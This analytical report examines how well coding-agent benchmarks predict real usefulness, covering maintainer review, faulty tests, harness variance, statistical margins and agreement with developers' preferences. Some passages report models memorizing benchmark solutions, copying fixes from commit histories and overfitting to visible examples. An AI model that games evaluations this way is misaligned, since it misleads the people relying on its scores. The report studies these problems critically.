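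Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the reported problem, although they had passed the benchmark's tests. An earlier study by METR (2025) found similar faults on 18 tasks from two large repositories. Agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood because its formatting, test coverage or general quality was poor. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the problem affects both small and large changes.

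METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. A developer working with an assistant can ask for the same revisions, so one more message may be enough to fix a patch that a maintainer would reject.

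### Whether maintainers would rank the models differently

The gap affects rankings only if maintainers accept passing patches from some models more often than from others. In METR's data, the share accepted ranged from about a third to a half, depending on the model. A model that passes the tests on 64% of tasks and has a third of those patches accepted would get 21% of tasks past a maintainer, compared with 30% for a model that passes on 60% and has half accepted.

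GPT-5 is the clearest case. METR calls it substantially weaker at code quality than the four Claude models in the study. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The table shows the estimates under both standards.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
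|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests and ties for last when scored by the maintainers' decisions. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both, so a developer who picked the top model would have made the same choice either way.

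The evidence for the change in order is fairly weak. SWE-bench Verified contains few very short tasks, so METR had to extrapolate to get figures like two minutes. The number of patches is also small. If maintainers accept half of one model's 60 patches and a third of another's, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so even the gap between the two models furthest apart is only borderline statistically significant. The study also includes only one model from outside Anthropic, so it can't show whether companies differ consistently in the quality of their models' code.

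METR also checked whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments was growing. Scores based on maintainers' judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18), but one maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the cause could be either the project or the reviewer.

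Newer models did much better on a more lenient check. Lu and colleagues built the benchmark CropChat from recorded sessions and had a language model grade its patches for clarity, design and fit with the repository. A patch had to be acceptable overall, with no fault that the model judged, in at least two of three gradings, serious enough to block a merge. This check rejected only 2.1% of the patches that had passed the tests, and it did not change the ranking of the four models.

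One reason for the difference from METR's result may be that patches pass a model's check against a written list more easily than a maintainer's review. Lu and colleagues also dropped any task whose original human solution failed the check, while METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human changes. The newer models may also write better code. No study has yet repeated METR's maintainer review with patches from 2026 models and also reported test results for those patches.

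The same check rejected 12.6% of passing patches on CropEnterprise, a set of 56 tasks from one company's code. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only model tested on it, passed the tests 21.4% of the time with both the Codex and OpenCode harnesses. After the quality check, its score fell to 20.8% with Codex and 15.5% with OpenCode. An established company codebase has more conventions that a patch can break, so developers working in one have more reason to look beyond test results.

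### Code that developers keep

Developers make a similar judgement each time they decide which of an agent's changes to commit. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into commits, while developers chose not to commit another 29.8%. Most of the remainder was code that the agent replaced before the commit, often because the developer had asked for a different version. Excluding the code that agents replaced, the survival rate was 65.4%.

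Survival is a rough measure of quality. An agent may write a short script just to find a bug, and that script counts as discarded code. Developers also commit code they have barely read. A larger share of code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code (65.0%) than in those where the developer also wrote some of it (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues say less careful checking could explain the difference.

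Benchmarks may count insecure code as a success, because their tests would not normally reveal security flaws. Code that lets an attacker read private files can still return the right answer to every ordinary request. Baumann and colleagues scanned commits with Semgrep, a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people alone. The agents are not necessarily responsible for the whole difference, because the two groups of commits may come from different kinds of project.

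Because nearly all the responses in SWE-chat came from Claude models, these figures can't show whether developers keep more code from models with higher benchmark scores.

### Partly finished work

A test-based score also depends on how much credit it gives for incomplete work. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 assignments in a simulated software company. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

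Each assignment starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. The agent has to find the remaining requirements by asking some of its 26 simulated colleagues and searching documents, chats and old code changes, which sometimes contradict one another. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the right colleague but got only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Like other models, it failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering.

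Agents had problems besides missing information. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, the share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Most of the extra passes must have come from assignments that still had other faults. In addition, 31% of the requirements that agents marked as completed failed their tests.

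An agent can pass most individual tests and still complete very few assignments, because a single failed test makes the whole assignment fail. If an assignment had ten independent tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all ten only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). At 95% per test, it would still complete only about 60% of assignments. Failures in real code tend to occur together, so complete success is more common than it would be if the tests were independent.

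All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite weakness, since it gives a nearly correct program the same score as an empty one. *Zero2Repo* (2026) asked agents to build whole repositories from a specification. Of the 121 submissions that failed, 95 had passed at least 90% of their hidden tests, and on one task an agent could pass 387 of 388 tests and still fail. A developer might fix the remaining fault in a few minutes, but a fault in how the program handles payments would make it unusable until someone found and fixed it.

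Models can rank differently depending on whether a benchmark counts the checks they pass or the tasks on which they fully succeed. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a set of 47 game-development tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91.3% of one main group of checks and Claude Opus 5 passed 90.4%, but Opus 5 fully succeeded on 24 tasks and Sol on 21. Both differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Astra led on both measures.

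Adding visible tests would not necessarily solve the problem. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents from requirements and example cases. The coding agents often fitted their work to the examples they could see and failed on new ones. In *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Scale AI reports a related weakness. Most models it tested could restructure code without breaking existing tests, but they missed some of the places that needed the same change or left unused code behind.

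### Faulty tests

All these results depend on the tests being right about the behaviour they do cover. OpenAI has audited two of the most widely used benchmarks and found many incorrect tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they reported.

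The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a model. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the total share of faulty tasks could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the problem statement didn't mention. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer wrote a new function called get_annotation for this. The tests import a function by that name, so a correct solution without one fails before the tests check what it does.

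In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour the task had not asked for. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems with a function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, well below OpenAI's minimum. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

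OpenAI's second audit, from July 2026, examined SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents then investigated those tasks by running code and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

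Some of these faults make a task too hard, as in the earlier audit, and others make it too easy. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Even by the smaller estimate of 200 broken tasks, only 531 others remain. The best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have included some broken ones.

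Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in a benchmark's overall score. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge 150 of GPT-5.6 Terra's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and compared its verdicts with the results of the official tests. The tests passed code that Astra judged wrong in 18.7% of the attempts, and failed code that it judged correct in 17.3%. Although the tests and Astra disagreed on 36% of the attempts, Terra's overall score was 54.7% by the tests and 53.3% by Astra's verdicts.

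The same comparison on DeepSWE gave a different result. The tests passed 26.0% of attempts, but the judge considered only 12.0% correct. The judge was a language model, which can also be wrong, so the gap is a reason to check the tests rather than to replace the score.

Faulty tests can also change a ranking. A test that requires a particular function name favours a model that happens to use that name, or that has seen it before.

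### Tasks that models have already seen

The repositories in SWE-bench Verified are public, so models can learn the solutions during training. OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which was not explicitly in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, a library for building websites, had added a parameter by that name around version 4.1.

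OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models could recall about each of the benchmark's tasks, letting it change its approach over up to 15 rounds. All three had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 described an exact fix from a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of a fix from little more than the task's ID number.

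The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, more than the typical lead at the top of a ranking. OpenAI's test shows that models from three companies had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result. If one model gained six points and another gained two, the first could rank higher without being better at code it had never seen.

Later scores suggest that the problem grew. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, so it must have solved at least 57 of the faulty tasks. It may have solved some by guessing what the tests required. But OpenAI's engineers thought that even the most capable person or model would find these tasks extremely difficult, so Claude Fable 5 probably remembered some of the solutions.

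Deng and colleagues presented SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as resistant to this kind of leakage. OpenAI's first audit partly supported that claim, finding fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified and no model that could reproduce a complete solution. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, but withdrew the recommendation after the second audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had by then removed the benchmark from its rankings because of another kind of leakage, in which some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

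OpenAI sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. It also decided which tasks to audit and what counted as broken. But it had created SWE-bench Verified, and its second audit contradicted advice it had given a few months earlier. Anyone can check the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified against the public code. The exact percentages depend more on the company's judgement, as the difference between 200 and 249 broken tasks shows.

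### Different harnesses and repeated runs

A score can also change when the model and the tests stay the same. Lu and colleagues ran four models on CropChat's 242 tasks with three harnesses and repeated each combination three times. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.4 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
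| GPT-5.5 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 |

Changing the harness moved Kimi K3's score by 8.4 points but GPT-5.5's and Terra's by little more than one. The four models rank in the same order with each harness, except that the two GPT models tie with OpenCode. The size of the lead is much less stable, as Kimi K3 beat Terra by 12.9 points with Codex but by 4.9 with Pi.

Part of Kimi K3's drop came from the 45-minute time limit, which it reached in 12.7% of attempts with Pi and 6.1% with Codex. Lu and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, but a developer willing to wait might have got a working solution from some of them. Even among the attempts that finished in time, Kimi K3 passed the tests less often with Pi (35.3%) than with Codex (42.9%).

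The effect of additional context can also depend on the harness. On Meta's Harvest benchmark, Jha and colleagues found that adding context files raised the score by 6.4 points with a weak harness and had no effect with a strong one. A company that compares models with a basic harness may therefore see an improvement that its developers would not notice in a product with a stronger harness.

Results also vary when the same run is repeated without changes. In CropChat, the agent succeeded in one or two of its three attempts for 22.8% of the combinations of task, model and harness. Kimi K3 with Codex solved 57.3% of the tasks at least once but only 23.8% every time. A developer can't tell from its single-attempt score of 39.3% whether trying again is likely to help.

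Most of this variation averages out over a whole benchmark. The estimated variance of a single attempt is 1/3 on tasks where the agent succeeds in one or two of three attempts, and zero on tasks where it gets the same result every time. The average variance across tasks is therefore 0.228 × 1/3, or 0.076. Over 242 tasks, the score from one complete run has a standard deviation of √(0.076/242), or about 1.8 percentage points, so two runs of the same model with the same harness would differ by less than 5 points about 95% of the time.

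Averaging three runs, as Lu and colleagues did, reduces that range to about 3 points. Kimi K3's score changed by 8.4 points, well outside that range, so the harness made a real difference. The changes of about one point for GPT-5.5 and Terra could easily be due to chance.

### How large a lead has to be

Even a perfectly repeatable score would depend on which tasks the benchmark happened to include. Suppose one model solves 80.0% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and another solves 69.2%, a lead of 10.8 points. If the tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of the lead is

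√(0.800 × 0.200/731 + 0.692 × 0.308/731) = 0.0226

or about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which is 4.4 points. The lead is therefore 10.8 points, give or take 4.4, and the better model would very probably stay ahead on another set of 731 tasks of the same kind.

The required lead is larger on benchmarks with fewer tasks. For two models that each solve around 75% of the tasks, it is 4.4 points with 731 tasks, 5.4 with the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 11.3 with the 113 in DeepSWE. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points on DeepSWE, far less than the 11.3 points required.

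The calculation is usually too cautious, because it treats the two models as if they had attempted different tasks. Both attempt the same ones, and they tend to find the same ones hard. In the example, the better model solves 79 more tasks than the other. If it alone solved 99 tasks and the other model alone solved 20, the standard error would be

√(99 + 20 − 79²/731)/731 = 0.0144

and the margin would shrink from 4.4 points to 2.8. This requires results for each task, which a pair of percentages on a leaderboard doesn't provide.

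Neither margin accounts for broken tasks. If 219 of the 731 tasks (30%) are broken and the better model's 79 extra solutions are spread evenly across all tasks, about 24 of them would be on broken tasks, leaving a lead of 55 on the 512 sound ones. The lead would still be 10.8 points, but its margin would widen to 5.3 points. If the better model instead leads because it memorized solutions that the faulty tests require, all 79 could be on broken tasks, and the two models would tie on the sound ones.

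## How far benchmark rankings agree with developers' preferences

To check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers need a second ranking of the same models, based on the reactions of developers who used them. Few researchers have collected one, and their results range from no agreement to moderately good agreement between the two rankings.

### Votes on code completions

Copilot Arena, which ranks models by developers' votes, allows the most direct comparison. Chi and colleagues compared its ranking of ten models with those of three fixed benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The rank correlations were, from highest to lowest, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15, so a model's rank on any one of these benchmarks was almost no help in predicting its rank in the votes.

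The votes agreed better with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers in a chat window. The correlation was 0.48 with its overall ranking and 0.62 with its ranking for coding questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that people's judgements capture qualities that fixed tests miss. They also found that smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than in the votes.

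Those two models came last in the votes. A benchmark that badly misplaces two of ten models can have a correlation near zero with the votes even if it orders the rest correctly. Suppose a benchmark ranked the other eight in the developers' order but moved these two from the bottom to the top. Eight models would each shift by two places and two models by eight, so the squared differences would add up to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160. The coefficient would be 1 − (6 × 160)/990, or 0.03. The pattern doesn't hold for every small model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well in the votes as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

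### How much ten models can show

Ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. To estimate the margin of error, statisticians usually convert the coefficient r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.378 for ten. For r = 0.10, z is also about 0.10, so its 95% interval runs from 0.10 − 1.96 × 0.378 = −0.64 to 0.84. Converting those limits back gives a range for r of −0.57 to 0.69. The same steps for 0.62 give −0.02 to 0.90.

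The two ranges overlap widely, so the study can't show that developers' votes agree better with Chatbot Arena than with fixed benchmarks. Some of the benchmark comparisons may include only eight of the ten models, which would widen the ranges further. Estimating a coefficient of 0.10 to within 0.2 would take about 100 models.

Those margins reflect how the results might differ with another set of models. For these ten, random variation in the votes can't explain the disagreement with the benchmarks. Chi and colleagues sort the models into three tiers, with three at the top, five in the middle and two at the bottom. The votes hardly distinguish the middle five. But even if a benchmark had reversed the order inside every tier, the coefficient would still have been 0.70 with all ten models, and at least 0.43 with any eight of them. The coefficients for all three benchmarks were far lower, so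 each benchmark must have put some models in a different tier.

The selection of models probably lowered the coefficients too. Suppose a benchmark score and a usefulness score each equal a model's true ability plus an independent error of the same typical size. The correlation between the two scores is then

r = (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of error)

If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a broad set of models and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation r is 100/125 = 0.8. If researchers compare only strong models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, r falls to 9/34, or about 0.26, even though the benchmark is just as accurate. Chi and colleagues' ten models were all among the better ones of 2024, and their estimated strengths were close together.

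Votes also depend on things other than whether the code is correct. Developers became less likely to accept either suggestion the longer they had to wait. The extension held back the faster suggestion until both were ready, so a fast model couldn't win by appearing first. To check for remaining effects, Chi and colleagues added differences in speed and length to the formula for the chance that one model beats another:

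P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁ × speed difference + γ₂ × length difference))

The length and speed differences are both normalised, and the speed difference is how much longer model i took. The estimate for length was 0.21 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), so developers tended to choose the longer suggestion. One unit of extra length helped a suggestion about as much as the gap between the first- and last-ranked models. The estimate for waiting time was −0.17 (interval −0.33 to 0.00). After adjusting for length and speed, the models fell into the same three tiers and only a few neighbours in the middle changed places, so these two factors can't account for the low correlations.

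The form of the task may explain more of the disagreement between benchmarks and votes. Most requests asked the model to fill in the middle of existing code, which none of the three benchmarks tests. Chi and colleagues also tested nine models on filling gaps in HumanEval solutions. With the extension's prompt, the resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the votes, depending on the layout. HumanEval problems are simpler than those in LiveCodeBench, so matching what the tool asks a model to do may matter more than difficulty. With nine models, though, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance.

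### Tests on developers' editing requests

EDIT-Bench covers more models, but it scores them with tests and doesn't record which answers developers preferred. Its results can still show whether other rankings also apply to tasks that developers set.

Chi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises on which companies often report results when they release a model. The correlation was 0.32 with a version of SWE-bench and 0.11 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. The first two comparisons covered 17 models and the third covered 30. These are Pearson correlations, which use the models' scores rather than their ranks, so one unusual result can change them considerably. For example, GPT-5 at its default setting scored below the smaller GPT-5 mini, partly because it made indentation mistakes in simple edits.

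Some of the published p-values don't match these figures. A p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The table compares the p-values in the November 2025 version of the paper with those calculated from the coefficient and the number of models.

| EDIT-Bench compared with | Shared models | Coefficient | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
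|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −0.27 to 0.65 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.56 | −0.26 to 0.45 |

The coefficient, p-value and number of models are consistent with each other only in the SWE-bench row. With 30 models, a p-value of 0.01 would require a coefficient of about 0.46, so at least one of the three figures in the Chatbot Arena row must be wrong. The same is true of the Aider Polyglot row. If the coefficients are correct, none of them clearly differs from zero, and only the Chatbot Arena comparison has enough models to make a strong correlation unlikely.

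Chi and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak agreement. Most coding questions in Chatbot Arena contain no code, and Aider Polyglot uses teaching exercises rather than problems developers needed to solve. EDIT-Bench gives the model highlighted code and requires a complete edited file. These differences could lower the correlation even if each ranking is accurate for its own kind of work.

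### Ratings of a coding agent

Completions and single edits are a small part of what current assistants do. For agents, the largest published comparison of benchmarks with user opinion comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people can use through a website. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people. The researchers ran different versions of the agent in different conversations. Each time the agent stopped, the site invited the user to rate its performance from one to five stars.

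Users rated only 1,747 of the sessions, about 5%. To get more from the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed code to the repository towards the end. They then estimated the average rating of each version as

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

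where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, and the model predicts 4.1 for those same sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The unrated sessions then appear to have gone 0.2 stars worse. With λ = 1 the estimate is 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8, and with λ = 0.5 it is 3.9. If the model overestimates all sessions equally, the errors cancel out.

With real ratings alone, the change in satisfaction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 could have been anywhere from −3.95% to 11.78%. Adding the predictions narrowed the range to between 1.99% and 8.06%, enough to conclude that satisfaction rose. The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. They were similar on most features, but people who left ratings had sent noticeably more messages, so the estimates may be more accurate for long conversations than for short ones.

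Chen and colleagues also sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4's benchmark gains over its predecessor had a correlation of 0.66 with its gains in user ratings. But GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, while users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher overall and on four types of task. The table shows those four, with positive numbers where GPT-5 did better.

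| Type of task | Difference in user ratings (%) | Difference on the matching benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |

On the other three types of task, GPT-5 led in both the benchmark and the ratings. The benchmark leader was therefore the model users preferred on four of the seven types, which is little better than chance.

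Behaviour in the sessions supports the ratings to some extent. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes. Chen and colleagues interpret this as users giving up earlier. That seems more likely than GPT-5 needing less correction, because people who are getting good results would normally push at least as much code.

The results for individual types of task are uncertain. The study ran four experiments with two versions each, so an even split would give each version about 218 ratings, or 31 per type of task. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the difference between two groups of 31 has a standard error of about 0.25 stars, or 6% of the average rating of 4.07. By this estimate, only the difference for writing code from scratch, out of the four, is clearly larger than chance would explain, though the predicted ratings may reduce the error somewhat.

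The overall correlation for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is even less certain. Chen and colleagues report it as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the figures in the table give about 0.30. With only seven data points, any of these results is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The evidence that users preferred the model with lower benchmark scores is stronger than the evidence for a negative correlation across tasks. Users were also rating their satisfaction with one agent, and Chen and colleagues note that the ratings may not fully reflect the quality of the work.

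### Cursor's comparison with its own users

Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, says its own benchmark, CursorBench, matches users' experience better than public benchmarks do. CursorBench consists of tasks from real sessions in the editor. In March 2026 the company published a chart comparing CursorBench and public benchmarks with measures from its live product. Those measures come from controlled experiments with users, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) calls the chart the most important evidence in Cursor's announcement.

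Cursor has many users, so it is well placed to notice when benchmark scores stop matching what people think of a model. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, reports that the company's evaluation team built CursorBench because of this mismatch, but gives no figures for it. The story calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because its editor offers every major model, but Cursor also sells its own model, Composer, so it has a stake in which benchmark people trust.

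Cursor also uses CursorBench, its in-house benchmark, to guide the training of its Composer models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists benchmarking with CursorBench among the ways the company kept training close to its users' work. Cursor started from another company's model, Kimi K2.5, and raised its CursorBench score from 36.0% to 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's harness, though Kimi K2.5's makers had reported 73.0% for the original model. The much larger gain on CursorBench could mean that Composer 2 is better at what Cursor's users ask for, or that it has adapted to the style of the test. Composer 2 did not rank first on CursorBench, however, since GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%.

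Outsiders can do little to check the comparison with live use. Critics quoted in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* complained that they could not find out exactly what CursorBench measures or how. Heloir Yan is more favourable, and in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (2026) credits Cursor with being the first to show that a coding benchmark predicts users' experience. Chi and colleagues and the OpenHands researchers had already compared benchmarks with users' judgements in 2025, though they mostly found poor agreement.

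A more convincing test would use models released after Cursor had finalized both the benchmark and the live measures. The company could publish its CursorBench ranking of those models first and the results from users later. Cursor built CursorBench to solve a mismatch it had already seen, so agreement on the models it was studying then is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new ones.

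A benchmark score that measures only whether code is correct could miss part of what users value. Epoch AI lists each model's CursorBench results separately for every level of reasoning effort, because a higher score can cost more and take longer. A developer waiting for a response might prefer a faster setting that solves slightly fewer tasks.

### Agreement across a wide range of ability

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that models that do well on one usually do well on others. If all the tests partly measure the same general coding ability, and developers benefit from that ability too, then a large difference in scores should carry over to real use. Cursor's scores for ten models are a good illustration because they compare CursorBench, whose tasks come from work in the editor, with two public tests. The table gives percentages from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Cursor measured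 them with its own harness, except for the Claude models' Terminal-Bench scores, which come from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.1 |
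| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |

CursorBench's ranking correlates with SWE-bench Multilingual's at 0.87 and with Terminal-Bench's at 0.88. Even with only ten models, the approximate 95% intervals start above 0.5. A developer who knew only the public scores could have guessed fairly well which models were in the upper half of CursorBench.

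The correlations drop when the comparison includes only the best models. Among the top five on CursorBench, they are 0.60 with SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.80 with Terminal-Bench. Correlations based on five models are very uncertain, but the formula for restricted range predicts a drop. CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual rank seven of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. In five of those seven pairs, the models scored within about three points of each other on CursorBench.

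The harness also affects how well the rankings agree. Developers usually see the scores that a model's maker publishes, and these were higher than Cursor's for several models. Replacing Cursor's SWE-bench Multilingual scores with the makers' wherever both exist lowers the correlation with CursorBench from 0.87 to 0.66.

All three tests agree on the order of successive models from the same company. They rank Composer 2 above Composer 1.5 and Composer 1, Claude Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 above GPT-5.2. In the OpenHands ratings, users likewise preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they also preferred it to a higher-scoring OpenAI model. Models from one company probably behave alike in many ways, such as how much they explain and when they stop to ask questions, so a comparison between versions may depend more on ability. These cases are few, but they suggest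 that a higher score is a better reason to move to a newer version of the same model than to switch companies.

These figures compare benchmarks with one another, and CursorBench does not measure preference, but they make it likely that large gaps reflect real differences between the models. The near-zero correlations from Copilot Arena don't contradict this, because its ten models were close together and the task was completing code in an editor. Heloir Yan likewise argues that public benchmarks still separate a mid-range model of 2024 from a leading one of 2026, and mainly fail to distinguish the top few.

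### Reversals between coding tasks

A general ability can explain the agreement between benchmarks only if companies don't train for one specific benchmark. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. The researchers, most of whom work at JetBrains, took seven models that others had trained on records of agents repairing SWE-bench-style issues and compared each with the model it started from.

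The four tests were as close to SWE-bench as possible without being the same task. Three used code from Django, the project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In these, a model had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written function, or find and repair a function that someone had broken. Shibaev and colleagues held back 359 functions for testing and checked the answers with Django's own test suite. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench.

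The extra training raised SWE-bench scores by between 13 and 33 percentage points, but scores on the other four tests fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in ten. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, went from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench. It scored 2.5 points higher than the original model on writing functions, but 5.0 points lower on finishing them, 7.2 lower on repairs and 2.9 lower on LiveCodeBench.

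Most of the changes are small, and 18 declines out of 28 could happen by chance if the training had no effect on other tasks, so Shibaev and colleagues interpret the results as a lack of improvement, with some real losses. A few models' scores dropped much more because the models stopped following instructions about answer format. One small model's score on writing functions fell from 52.9% to 5.9%.

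Across the ten models in the study, the SWE-bench ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the ranking for writing functions, 0.43 with LiveCodeBench, 0.31 with repairing code and 0.07 with finishing half-written functions. Finishing half-written functions is the closest of these to what developers asked of the models in Copilot Arena, where agreement with benchmarks was also near zero. However, the ten models are not a representative sample, because seven of them are versions of the other three that researchers had trained for SWE-bench.

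The study also found a reversal between two models without that extra training. Qwen3-32B beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench, 23.0% to 7.0%, and on LiveCodeBench, 61.0% to 28.2%, but it did worse at finishing half-written functions, 43.5% to 60.2%. That gap of 16.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error with 359 functions is about 3.7 points. The reversal may be partly because Alibaba, which makes both models, built the older one specifically for code. Shibaev and colleagues call the reversal suggestive because it comes from only one pair of models.

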